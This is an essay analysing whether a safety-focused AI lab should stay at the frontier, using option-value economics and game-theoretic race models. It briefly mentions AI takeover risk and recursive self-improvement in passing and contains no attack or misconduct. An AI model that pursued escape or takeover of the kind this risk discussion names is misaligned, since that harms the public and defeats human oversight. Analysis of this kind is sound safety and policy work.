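# The option value of keeping a safety-focused AI lab at the frontier

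## The argument for staying at the frontier

A frontier AI lab is a company whose models are as capable as any in existence, or at most a few months behind the best. The frontier moves as the strongest models improve, so a lab that stops improving its models falls behind. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's newest, Claude Fable 5.2, on one composite index of capability and trailed it by three points on another.

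Anthropic is a safety-focused lab, meaning that it gives reducing catastrophic risk from AI as a main reason for its existence. The term describes the company's stated aim and is not a judgment of its conduct. Anthropic says it builds the technology it fears because a careful developer at the frontier can do things for safety that nobody further back can. Such a developer, it argues, can show that safe methods work on the best models, get a hearing from governments, and act when action matters. Most of these benefits lie in the future and depend on events, while the drawbacks, including a faster race, are immediate. The argument therefore rests heavily on option value, the worth of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of committing now.

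The blogger Dubach writes that Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. Members of the founding team had worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, showing that AI models improve predictably with size, and had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that they measured these trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would hold at costs up to $10 billion, with large consequences for the economy and national security. He recalled that OpenAI's leaders broadly shared this belief in scaling. OpenAI had made its own earlier version of the argument for staying at the frontier.

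The argument concerns a critical period, when AI nears the ability to do most AI research and decisions about it become hard to reverse. That ability matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. A delay of a few months could matter more during this period than a delay of years did earlier. Amodei (2026) called the coming time a "rite of passage" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that very powerful AI was likely if scaling held for another year or two. Preparation has to come earlier still, and an Anthropic researcher, in *The Checklist*, places most of the safety work before transformative AI arrives.

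Opinions on when an intelligence explosion might happen moved sharply in November 2026, after METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported on how fast AI was speeding up AI research. Zvi's *AI #194* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then took 2027 as his baseline, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a material risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi thought that people had updated too far and that life in 2029 might look mostly normal. The date matters to the strategy because a lab needs fewer resources to stay at the frontier for one year than for ten.

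### From "not far behind" to "in front"

In March 2023, Anthropic argued that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study, and that they can't design ways of detecting and fixing safety problems entirely in advance. It granted that this alone doesn't require the largest models, but gave several reasons for thinking small ones wouldn't be enough. Large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes abruptly, and the most serious dangers may appear only near human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from them.

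Someone has to run an institution that can work with frontier models and also prioritizes safety, and Anthropic called this "a major reason" for its existence. It acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". The company says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

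This argument requires a lab to be close to the frontier but not to lead it. Some early supporters seem to have understood it that way. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's ethics and strategy, *What could be more topical on the EAF...*, includes a summary of one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The critic alleges private assurances, and the 2023 post contains no such pledge.

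By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's language had changed. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists its voluntary steps, which include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also told reporters that the technology had "very real risks". In remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026), he echoed the president's line that whoever wins AI wins, and added that "we can win safe".

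The sentence "you can't do safety from second place" comes from the aftermath of the same event, but its speaker is uncertain. It appears in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, published during a dispute over the company's leaked draft bill. Calvin was accusing the company of inconsistency, and he listed the remark alongside its huge purchases of computing power and the loosening of its safety policy. His entry, which Zvi reprints, attributes the comment to Anthropic after the accord but gives neither a name nor the surrounding words, so it doesn't support attributing the remark to Amodei personally. Amodei replied to Calvin at length in October and, by Zvi's account, agreed that the last three items, including this one, "could have been handled better", which looks like regret over a real remark rather than a denial.

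Amodei made a more careful claim in the reply. He wrote that much of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy he had held for years, the "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and rivals then feel pressure to match it. He wrote that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A lab in second place, a month or two behind the leader, is still at the frontier. The reply therefore supports staying among the leaders, while the remark after the accord makes first place a condition of doing safety at all.

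In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described Anthropic's founding idea, that by operating in the right way the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. Other developers would adopt its published safety techniques, its good practices would attract talented people and push competitors to follow, and its detailed risk analyses would improve public oversight. His evidence that competitors follow comes from his own experience of hiring. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and "almost without fail" those companies soon become more interested in it. He added that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. That is hard to reconcile with the sentence about second place, which treats the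 order of finish as decisive.

He was also blunter than Anthropic had been in 2023 about the strategy's downside. The strategy works better for the leading company, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He conceded many mistakes but still held that the record validates the strategy. He now wants the industry to slow down during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", and proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. However, he says that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

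All these versions also depend on a premise Dubach states explicitly, that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-aligned labs are at the frontier. If that is right, a careful lab that withdraws changes little except who is in front. But if the lab's own models, revenue and hiring push rivals to move faster, withdrawal would slow AI development somewhat, and it becomes much harder to show that the world is better with Anthropic than without it. Amodei can't treat this second possibility as negligible, given his admission about acceleration.

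### What has to happen before the position pays

An option is a right to do something later without any duty to do it. Suppose a woman working abroad keeps renting her old flat because her father at home is ill and she may have to return at short notice. Her option is the chance to move back in at once. The rent is the holding cost, and moving in is the exercise of the option. She may pay for years, never need the flat and still have acted sensibly. But the rent is wasted if she wouldn't leave her job when her father needed her, and mostly wasted if her sister has a spare room near him.

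For a safety-focused lab, exercising the option means using its frontier position to take a safety action, such as a delay, a disclosure or a demand on government. The holding cost is the added risk and expense of staying at the frontier. Unlike the tenant, who pays her own rent to keep the flat, the lab leaves much of the risk from a faster race to people who never agreed to the arrangement. Formal option theory addresses when such a right is worth holding, but a simpler approach is to ask what must happen before each promised benefit arrives.

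**Credible safety demonstrations.** Anthropic's own products may become safer as soon as a safety method works on them. For the benefit to spread, outsiders must be able to check the method, and rivals must adopt it before the critical period is over. Adoption is the uncertain part. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties model capabilities to required safeguards. It said then that it had hoped the original would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, interpreted the company as suggesting that this had not happened.

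A frontier lab could also demonstrate that safety methods don't work. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable, and said its role there would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". The lab would first have to recognize the scenario, and Anthropic warned that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot" and that safety might look easy until very powerful systems exist. The lab would then have to publish findings that damage its own business, and governments and competitors would have to believe them.

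Staying at the frontier can give a lab a say in government decisions, but this lowers risk only if officials face a real choice, want the lab's view and change course because of it. The lab must also ask for something that lowers risk, which may not suit its business. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto (2026) argues that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the true catalyst when the Trump administration considered government review of new models in May 2026. Anthropic had described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The plan became voluntary after Trump objected to parts of it. Alberto is inferring motives, and he also reports other causes, including the departure of an adviser strongly opposed to regulation. Still, his account shows why frontier status might matter in Washington, because a lab with a weaker model could not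 have shown officials such capabilities.

Timing limits this benefit as well. Amodei said in June that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a "country of geniuses" in the years that Congress may need to act. He said that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far mostly sought measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Those measures are also options, and they are useful only if a government later uses them.

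**Action at a decisive moment.** A lab several months ahead of its nearest rival might find signs that it cannot control its next model. It could then use its lead for safety work while others catch up. This would help only if the moment came while the lab still had a lead, the lab recognised it, its leaders accepted the loss of revenue, and the months gained were enough to fix something or get others to stop. If each condition independently had a 70 percent chance, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop is a promise about such a moment. In his reply to Calvin, he offered a smaller precedent, saying that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June.

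A frontier lab also produces immediate benefits. Its researchers can study the failures of current models and test safeguards on them. In the same reply, as Zvi reprints it, Amodei said that Anthropic's biological safeguards had already blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for weapons. These benefits arrive whether or not a decisive moment does, so they offset the holding cost and aren't part of the option value. Some of them don't require owning a frontier model. Outside researchers with good access can find many of the same flaws, and Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies relies on this.

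### How much of this needs the lead

Amodei claimed that the race to the top works better for the leading company. He added in a footnote that, contrary to a common assumption, it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading; "it just doesn't work quite as powerfully". The value of leading is therefore the difference between what a leader can achieve and what a close follower can achieve.

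If, to use invented numbers, a leading lab has a 20 percent chance of shifting its rivals' practices and a lab a few months behind has a 15 percent chance, only the extra five points can justify whatever added speed the leader needs to stay in front. The follower probably also accelerates the field less, if Amodei is right that being ahead is what accelerates it. A defender of leading has to show that the five-point gain in influence outweighs the extra acceleration.

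The footnote covers only the race to the top, and the other benefits depend on the lead to different degrees. Access to government seems to depend on it least, since Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. A striking model may win a lab more attention than that access does, as with Mythos, but a close follower can have a striking model too. Delay depends more on the lead, because only a leader can hold back the frontier by pausing, and only until the next developer arrives. The best case for being first rather than close therefore rests on the decisive moment, the benefit that depends on the most conditions.

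## When a right to act later is worth paying for

A lab that stays at the frontier so it can act at a decisive moment pays every year for something it may never use. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to build on wild land before anyone knew what the land was worth. They gave "option value" an exact meaning, narrower than the one it usually has in arguments about AI.

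### Wild land and widget factories

The basic case comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with two periods, in each of which a public authority decides whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. The authority knows what each choice would yield now, but learns what each would yield in the second period only when that period begins. Development is permanent, so the authority can use that information to decide whether to develop only if it preserved the land in the first period.

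Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through a version in which development turns out either well or badly. An authority that waits gets the later gain if things turn out well and avoids the loss if they turn out badly. It should build at once only if the first-period benefits exceed the probability of the bad outcome times the size of the loss. The size of the possible later gain doesn't matter, because waiting doesn't forfeit it. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which the authority then weighs against its costs in the usual way, so an irreversible project can still be justified.

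In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result while studying a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the average anyway.

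The correction they left out is the option value:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the payoffs of the two courses of action, and E is the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what the decision-maker expects to get if she learns first and then takes the better course. The second is what she expects if she commits today to the course that looks better. The difference is never negative, since after learning more she can still do what she would have done anyway. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that depended on people's dislike of risk.

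Companies face the same kind of choice. In *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), Myers observed that a firm's growth opportunities resemble call options, which are rights to buy something later at a set price. He called them "real options", and their value depends on further investment that the firm may or may not make. Dixit and Pindyck developed the idea in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm is considering building a widget factory whose cost it can't recover. The price of widgets will either rise or fall next period and then stay there. If the firm waits one period, it can see which way the price moved and build only if it rose.

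Fisher argued that the value of waiting in this model has the same form as the value of waiting to develop land. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two measures more carefully. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the land stays preserved, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving the land once learning is taken into account. The difference matters for a lab because learning can be valuable even when the position that makes it possible costs more than it returns.

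An authority keeps its option on wild land by leaving the land undeveloped, while a company usually gets a growth option by spending money. A frontier lab's option is like the company's, because it lapses if the lab stops building better models.

### A decisive moment in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying at the frontier adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe but gives a lab a 30 percent chance of being able to act at a decisive moment, for example by delaying its next model. Acting would either cut the risk by 10 points or raise it by 10, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead. Beforehand, the two outcomes are equally likely.

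A lab that commits in advance to acting can expect to reduce risk by 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) = 0 points, the same as a lab that commits to doing nothing. If the lab first learns which case it is in and acts only when that helps, it can expect to reduce risk by 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 points. But keeping the lab at the frontier adds 2 points of risk, so the world is half a point riskier overall. The lab would break even if the chance of a decisive moment were 40 percent instead of 30, or if the stakes were a little over 13 points instead of 10.

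The 1.5 points depend on several conditions, including that new information arrives before the choice. If the lab can't tell the helpful case from the harmful one until after it has acted, the value falls back to zero, and if its evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time, the value is 0.9. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay in general gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

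The lab must also be able and willing to change its plans in response to what it learns. A lab gains nothing from the evidence if it would always delay its model or never delay it. If the lab would go through with a delay in only half of the cases where delay helps, the option is worth 0.75 points. The option must also still be open when the lab needs it. It may have lapsed because a rival caught up or because a government already made the decision that the lab hoped to influence. Unlike a financial option, it has no stated expiry date, so the lab may learn that it has lapsed only when it tries to use it.

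Finally, staying at the frontier has to add to what the lab could do from elsewhere. Fisher and Hanemann's *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986) makes the general version of this point for pollution control. When each choice leaves some room for later decisions, the correct adjustment is the value of future information after one choice minus its value after the other. Suppose a lab that had left the frontier could still advise governments at the decisive moment and expect to cut the risk by half a point that way. Staying would then add 1 point instead of 1.5.

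The size of such values in practice is uncertain even for land and water. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect mattered considerably less than more ordinary problems, such as valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey about a lake in Iowa, with only 158 respondents, found that the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three quarters of what people would pay for cleaner water. If AI resembles the Costa Rican case, an ordinary question, such as how much the lab speeds up the field, will matter more than the value of deciding later.

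In debates about AI labs, people often use "option value" for any benefit that might come later. If acting at the decisive moment in the example instead has a 90 percent chance of helping, committing in advance to act is worth 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 2.4 points, and learning first whether acting would help is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7. The position is worth more than the 2 points given up to hold it, but only 0.3 of the 2.7 points is option value. The other 2.4 points are the ordinary expected benefit of acting if the moment arrives.

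The looser usage can hide what an argument depends on. If rivals copy a lab's safety methods, the benefit doesn't require any later decision by the lab, so the four conditions don't apply. A claim that the lab will hold back a dangerous model does depend on all four. The same benefit can also be counted twice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree with a critic that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to the other benefits, because it comes out of a decision analysis that already takes learning into account. Someone who adds up the expected gains from influence and delay, assuming that the lab will act only when action helps, has already counted the option value.

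### The lab's option and society's

The main theoretical objection to the lab's case starts from Arrow and Fisher's own model, in which the party that avoids the irreversible step keeps the option. Advancing AI capabilities is itself irreversible, because researchers can't unlearn a method and a company that has seen a rival succeed knows that success is possible. Each advance therefore leaves society with fewer choices about when, and whether, to build the next system. On this view, the lab keeps its own option by using up part of society's option to wait, and the holding cost has to include that loss.

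A lab also has reasons to undervalue what society loses. In the model of *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource*, private developers invest more than is best for society. A lab is likely to do the same, because it bears only part of the risk it adds. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, lists three things that make a decision a real option: a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. An option on shares has a limited downside because the buyer can lose only its price. The lab's investors can likewise lose only what they put in, but everyone else's losses have no such limit.

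One answer is that the lab's work produces the information society needs in order to choose well. Anthropic's 2023 case for working on large models rested largely on this argument. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when only development can produce the information. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. But they doubt that oil is typical. Biologists can study a forest's plants for medical uses without clearing the land.

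They therefore ask how much development, if any, is needed to get the information. Frontier AI partly supports each side. If some dangers appear only in the most capable models, somebody has to build those models, though not necessarily the lab that studies them. A lab can also build a model to study it without selling it, as Anthropic says it did with the first Claude in 2022. Building a model only for study is closer to drilling an exploratory well than to developing an oil field, and the argument from learning supports it better than it supports a commercial race.

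Defenders of the lab also reply that society has no option to wait, because others will advance anyway, so the lab's own option may be the only one left to protect. The economic literature offers some support, since inaction can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper describes lakes in which pollution can displace trout permanently. Authorities that control the pollution can allow it again if they later find that the lake was in no danger, but if they do nothing and the trout disappear, later controls may not bring them back. A defender could say that the lab is in a similar position, because it can stay now and leave later, but if it leaves, it may never raise the money or regain the staff to return.

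Both sides may therefore involve an irreversible loss. The OECD chapter finds the same conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the warming that follows delay can't be reversed. Calling one side's loss irreversible doesn't settle the matter, because the losses still have to be compared.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of waiting. In the model, a short pause reduces the danger still ahead because researchers learn how to make later development safer, but it also adds the danger people face during the pause itself. The net saving per month is m × A − w, where m is the rate at which learning reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger during the pause. In one worked case, a twelve-month pause lowers the chance of disaster from about 75 percent to 40 percent. The twelve months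 count as only about seven and a half "effective" months, because each month of learning leaves less danger for the next month to reduce.

Defenders reply that w is large. If one lab pauses while its rivals continue, the danger from the rivals' systems remains, and the pause may save little or nothing. But this assumes that the rivals' speed doesn't depend on the lab, which Amodei's admission about acceleration makes doubtful. If the lab's presence brings dangerous systems forward by three months, society loses three months of learning, even if the rivals would have built those systems eventually.

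The reply also assumes that nobody could get the rivals to stop together. If governments or the companies themselves could, the right comparison would be with a joint pause, during which w would be much lower, and the calculation would have to include the lab's effect on the chances of such a pause. A lab at the frontier might make a joint pause more likely by asking for one, or less likely by giving politicians a company they want to see win. Competition also affects the options themselves, since holders who fear that a rival will move first may use theirs too early or not at all. If rivals would take away most but not all of society's time to wait, the loss of the rest still counts against the lab.

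### When the holder cannot let go

An option is valuable partly because the holder can drop it. A lab may plan to stay at the frontier only while that is worthwhile, but leaving gets harder once employees depend on it for salaries and shares, customers have built products on its models, and investors expect a return. By the time the evidence shows that it should leave, it may be unable to do so in practice.

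The right to leave later also affects the value of entering. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that an option to reduce capacity later generally raises a firm's incentive to invest now. A firm that counts on an exit it doesn't have will therefore invest too much. Suppose that staying for a second year brings a benefit of 3 points, and that the cost will be either 1 point or 5, with equal probability. A lab that can leave when the cost is 5 has an expected gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. A lab that can't leave has an expected gain of zero, because it gains 2 points half the time and loses 2 points the other half.

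In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that the chance to abandon a project is often illusory. Investing in stages doesn't create an option, they say, because the flexibility comes from being able to abandon the investment. The holder of a share option can watch a market price that her own behaviour doesn't affect, and on a fixed date she either uses the option or lets it expire. A company developing a technology changes the value of its project by working on it, and has no market price to consult and usually no deadline.

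Failure is also hard to prove. A team that misses a technical target has shown only that it couldn't reach it with that much time and money. It can always propose another method or ask for another year. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely has the same problem. No experiment can establish that safe AI is impossible, because the next safety method might work even if all the earlier ones failed. Unless the lab sets a more specific test in advance, it could remain unsure in good faith for a very long time.

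Adner and Levinthal also distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option". An executive with many projects holds options and can end one without much harm to herself, while the managers of a single project are the option, and their careers depend on its survival. Managers at one high-technology firm described a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving. A company that makes almost nothing except frontier AI models is in the position of the project managers, whereas Google could close one line of models and still have a large business.

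Adner and Levinthal's remedy is for a firm to fix a project's scope, milestones and deadline at the start, when nobody yet has much to lose, so that it can abandon the project on time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was partly an attempt at this, and the company has since loosened it. Adner and Levinthal accept that a firm following such rigid rules may throw away discoveries made along the way. They also suggest testing whether a firm really manages its investments as options by checking whether it abandons projects earlier and more often than other firms do.

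*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, by McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow in the same issue of the *Academy of Management Review*, rejects this standard as too narrow. A firm can also change the scale of a project or turn it to another use, and these choices have value even if it never quits. The paper adds that a firm learns as it goes, so criteria fixed at the start may rest on poor information. This is a fair defence of a lab's smaller options, such as delaying one release or restricting who can use a model. These disrupt much less than leaving the frontier, so fewer people inside the company have reason to prevent them. The defence helps less with the promise to stop altogether, since a lab that is free to revise its criteria as it learns is also free to revise them because stopping has become expensive.

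A third article in that issue, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that firms keep funding failing projects mainly when they are regulated or don't seek profit. This may well be true of ordinary investments, since a company that keeps losing money on them eventually runs short. But a safety-focused lab might need to stop a project that is making a great deal of money, and commercial pressure would then work against stopping.

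Myers noticed in 1977 that a firm with risky debt may pass up a worthwhile investment because its shareholders would pay for it while part of the gain went to its creditors. The split is worse when a lab delays a model for safety, because most of the benefit goes to the public and most of the cost falls on the lab's owners and staff. An outside party with the power to order the delay would not face that conflict. Adner and Levinthal consider a milder version of this arrangement, the joint venture, whose separate legal form should make a project easier to monitor and abandon, but they report mixed evidence that firms manage to get out and limit their losses.

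## What models and simulations of AI races imply

The risk a careful lab adds by staying at the frontier depends on how its rivals respond. Game theorists study these responses with small models in which each developer chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others face the same choice. Building such a model requires stating exactly what makes the race dangerous, and a lab that hopes to make a race safer has to change one of those things. The probabilities these models produce aren't forecasts.

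### Teams, secrets and skill

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works, and if the system fails, it causes a disaster.

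A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since full precautions lower a team's score by exactly one point, µ measures how much more skill matters than risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by skipping precautions.

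They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. If no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on µ and not on the number of teams. It also makes the team's system more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n teams. Each team therefore has less reason for care when there are more teams, and chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters, and the leader's safety level is that gap divided by e, again capped at 1.

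With µ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

If µ, the weight of skill relative to risk-taking, falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams with enmity 1 rises from 42 to 83 percent. Adding teams can lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. A larger field is then more likely to produce a highly capable winner, who has less reason to take risks.

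On these numbers, a third lab that joins a two-lab race makes the race more dangerous, whatever the lab's intentions. But the entrant in the model is just like the teams already racing, while a safety-focused lab claims to be different.

The finding that secrecy is safer also depends on how the winner is decided. In the original race, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) add luck, so that a small lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing a win. The race then generally becomes less dangerous, and public knowledge of capabilities often makes it safer, because teams that learn they are far apart stop cutting corners to beat each other.

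They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more safety depends on the loser's precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be the teams that cut corners and partly because each team relies on the others' care. This weakens the case for trying to win safely, since a careful lab could finish first and still not prevent a disaster caused by the lab behind it.

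### How far a lead stretches

The formula for fully informed teams shows what a lead is worth. Suppose Lab A is ahead of Lab B, complete safety work on the next model would take six months, and half the work gives half the protection. B values A's success half as much as its own, so enmity is 0.5. The table also includes the case where B finds A's success as bad as a disaster.

| A's lead | Safety work A can afford, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Safety work A can afford, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster |
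|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 0% | 3 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 33% | 2 months | 67% |
| 1 month | 2 months | 67% | 1 month | 83% |
| None | None | 100% | None | 100% |

With a lead of only two months, A can spend four months on safety without giving B a reason to undercut it. B could win only by doing less than two months of safety work, which would give its system less than a one-in-three chance of working. If B lets A win, A's system has a two-in-three chance of working. B values A's success half as much as its own, so letting A win is worth as much to B as a one-in-three chance of its own success. If A took five months instead, B could win with almost three months of safety work and a nearly even chance of success, so it would undercut A and win the race.

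Each month that lab B gains on the leader, lab A, reduces A's safety work by two months and raises the chance of disaster by about 33 percentage points. When enmity is 1, B would accept any risk to stop A from winning, so A can do only as many months of safety work as it has months of lead without losing the race.

With a third lab in the race, Lab A's decision to stay can lower or raise the risk, depending on the gaps between the labs. Suppose Lab C trails Lab B, and enmity is 0.5 between all three. If A leads B by two months and B leads C by one, the chance of disaster is 33 percent with A in the race. Without A, B would lead by only one month and the chance would be 67 percent, so A's presence halves the risk. But if A leads B by one month and B leads C by two, A's presence doubles the risk from 33 to 67 percent, because the leader's margin is one month instead of two. A lab that is barely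 ahead can therefore raise the risk by being in front, even if it is as careful as the race allows.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If A has a one-month lead and persuades B to care half as much about who wins, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and A has time for four months of safety work instead of two, the same gain as from doubling its lead. A lab can work on reducing enmity without being first. If its push to get ahead makes rivals more afraid of its success, the increase in enmity may cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

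### Better safety methods and faster models

Staying at the frontier is also supposed to spread good safety methods. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe have modelled what happens when those methods spread perfectly. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the results and introduces an interactive version of their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model.

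In the model, companies compete to build a risky technology. Each chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. Better performance brings a larger reward if no disaster happens, but also more risk. A new safety method shifts the curve, so companies can get the same performance with less risk or better performance with the same risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each accept a 10 percent risk of disaster to reach a performance of 100. A new method cuts the risk of reaching 100 to 5 percent. Each company can now reach 120 at a 10 percent risk, and if one does, the other will want to follow. Both may end up at 120, with neither ahead and the risk back at 10 percent. Economists call this risk compensation. Cyclists who ride faster because they are wearing helmets do the same, but competition gives companies a further reason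 to do it.

The result changes when companies are already close to the highest performance they can afford. They can't easily use a safer method to go faster, so the risk falls. Oddly, this means safety improvements help most reliably when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already pushing performance to its limit. Companies that hold back out of caution have room to speed up, so only large improvements are sure to make them safer overall. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement could even raise the total risk in special cases, but considers this highly unlikely in practice.

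If rivals adopt a safety-focused lab's methods, that alone doesn't show that the lab has reduced risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing stronger ones. People do benefit from better technology at the same level of risk, but the lab promised lower risk. Judging whether it kept that promise requires checking how rivals used the added reliability, as well as whether they adopted the methods.

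In related models, helping careful players has similarly uncertain effects. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let competitors divide their spending between safety and performance, and study how the price of computing power affects that choice. They find that subsidising the more safety-conscious competitors does not reliably make the race safer. The results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) are more favourable to having a lead. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. In those cases, a lead may keep the laggard from using the technology early, provided that the leader's own work doesn't help the laggard catch up.

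### Why both players deploy early

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) reaches a bleaker result by modeling two players that each hold an option to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work that people can. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the same payoffs could describe two companies.

AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It does what people want with probability π, and otherwise it causes a global catastrophe that costs each player D. The probability π rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the second player gets no part of the prize, the payoffs are:

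first to deploy = πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = −(1 − π)D

Let V be 25, I be 10, D be 100 and π be 0.8. Going first yields 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and coming second yields −20. Each player would therefore rather go first, although even the first ends up with a loss. If both waited until safety research had raised π to 0.95, the first would get 8.75 and the second −5, so both would be better off. But a player who waits alone gets −20, because its rival deploys now.

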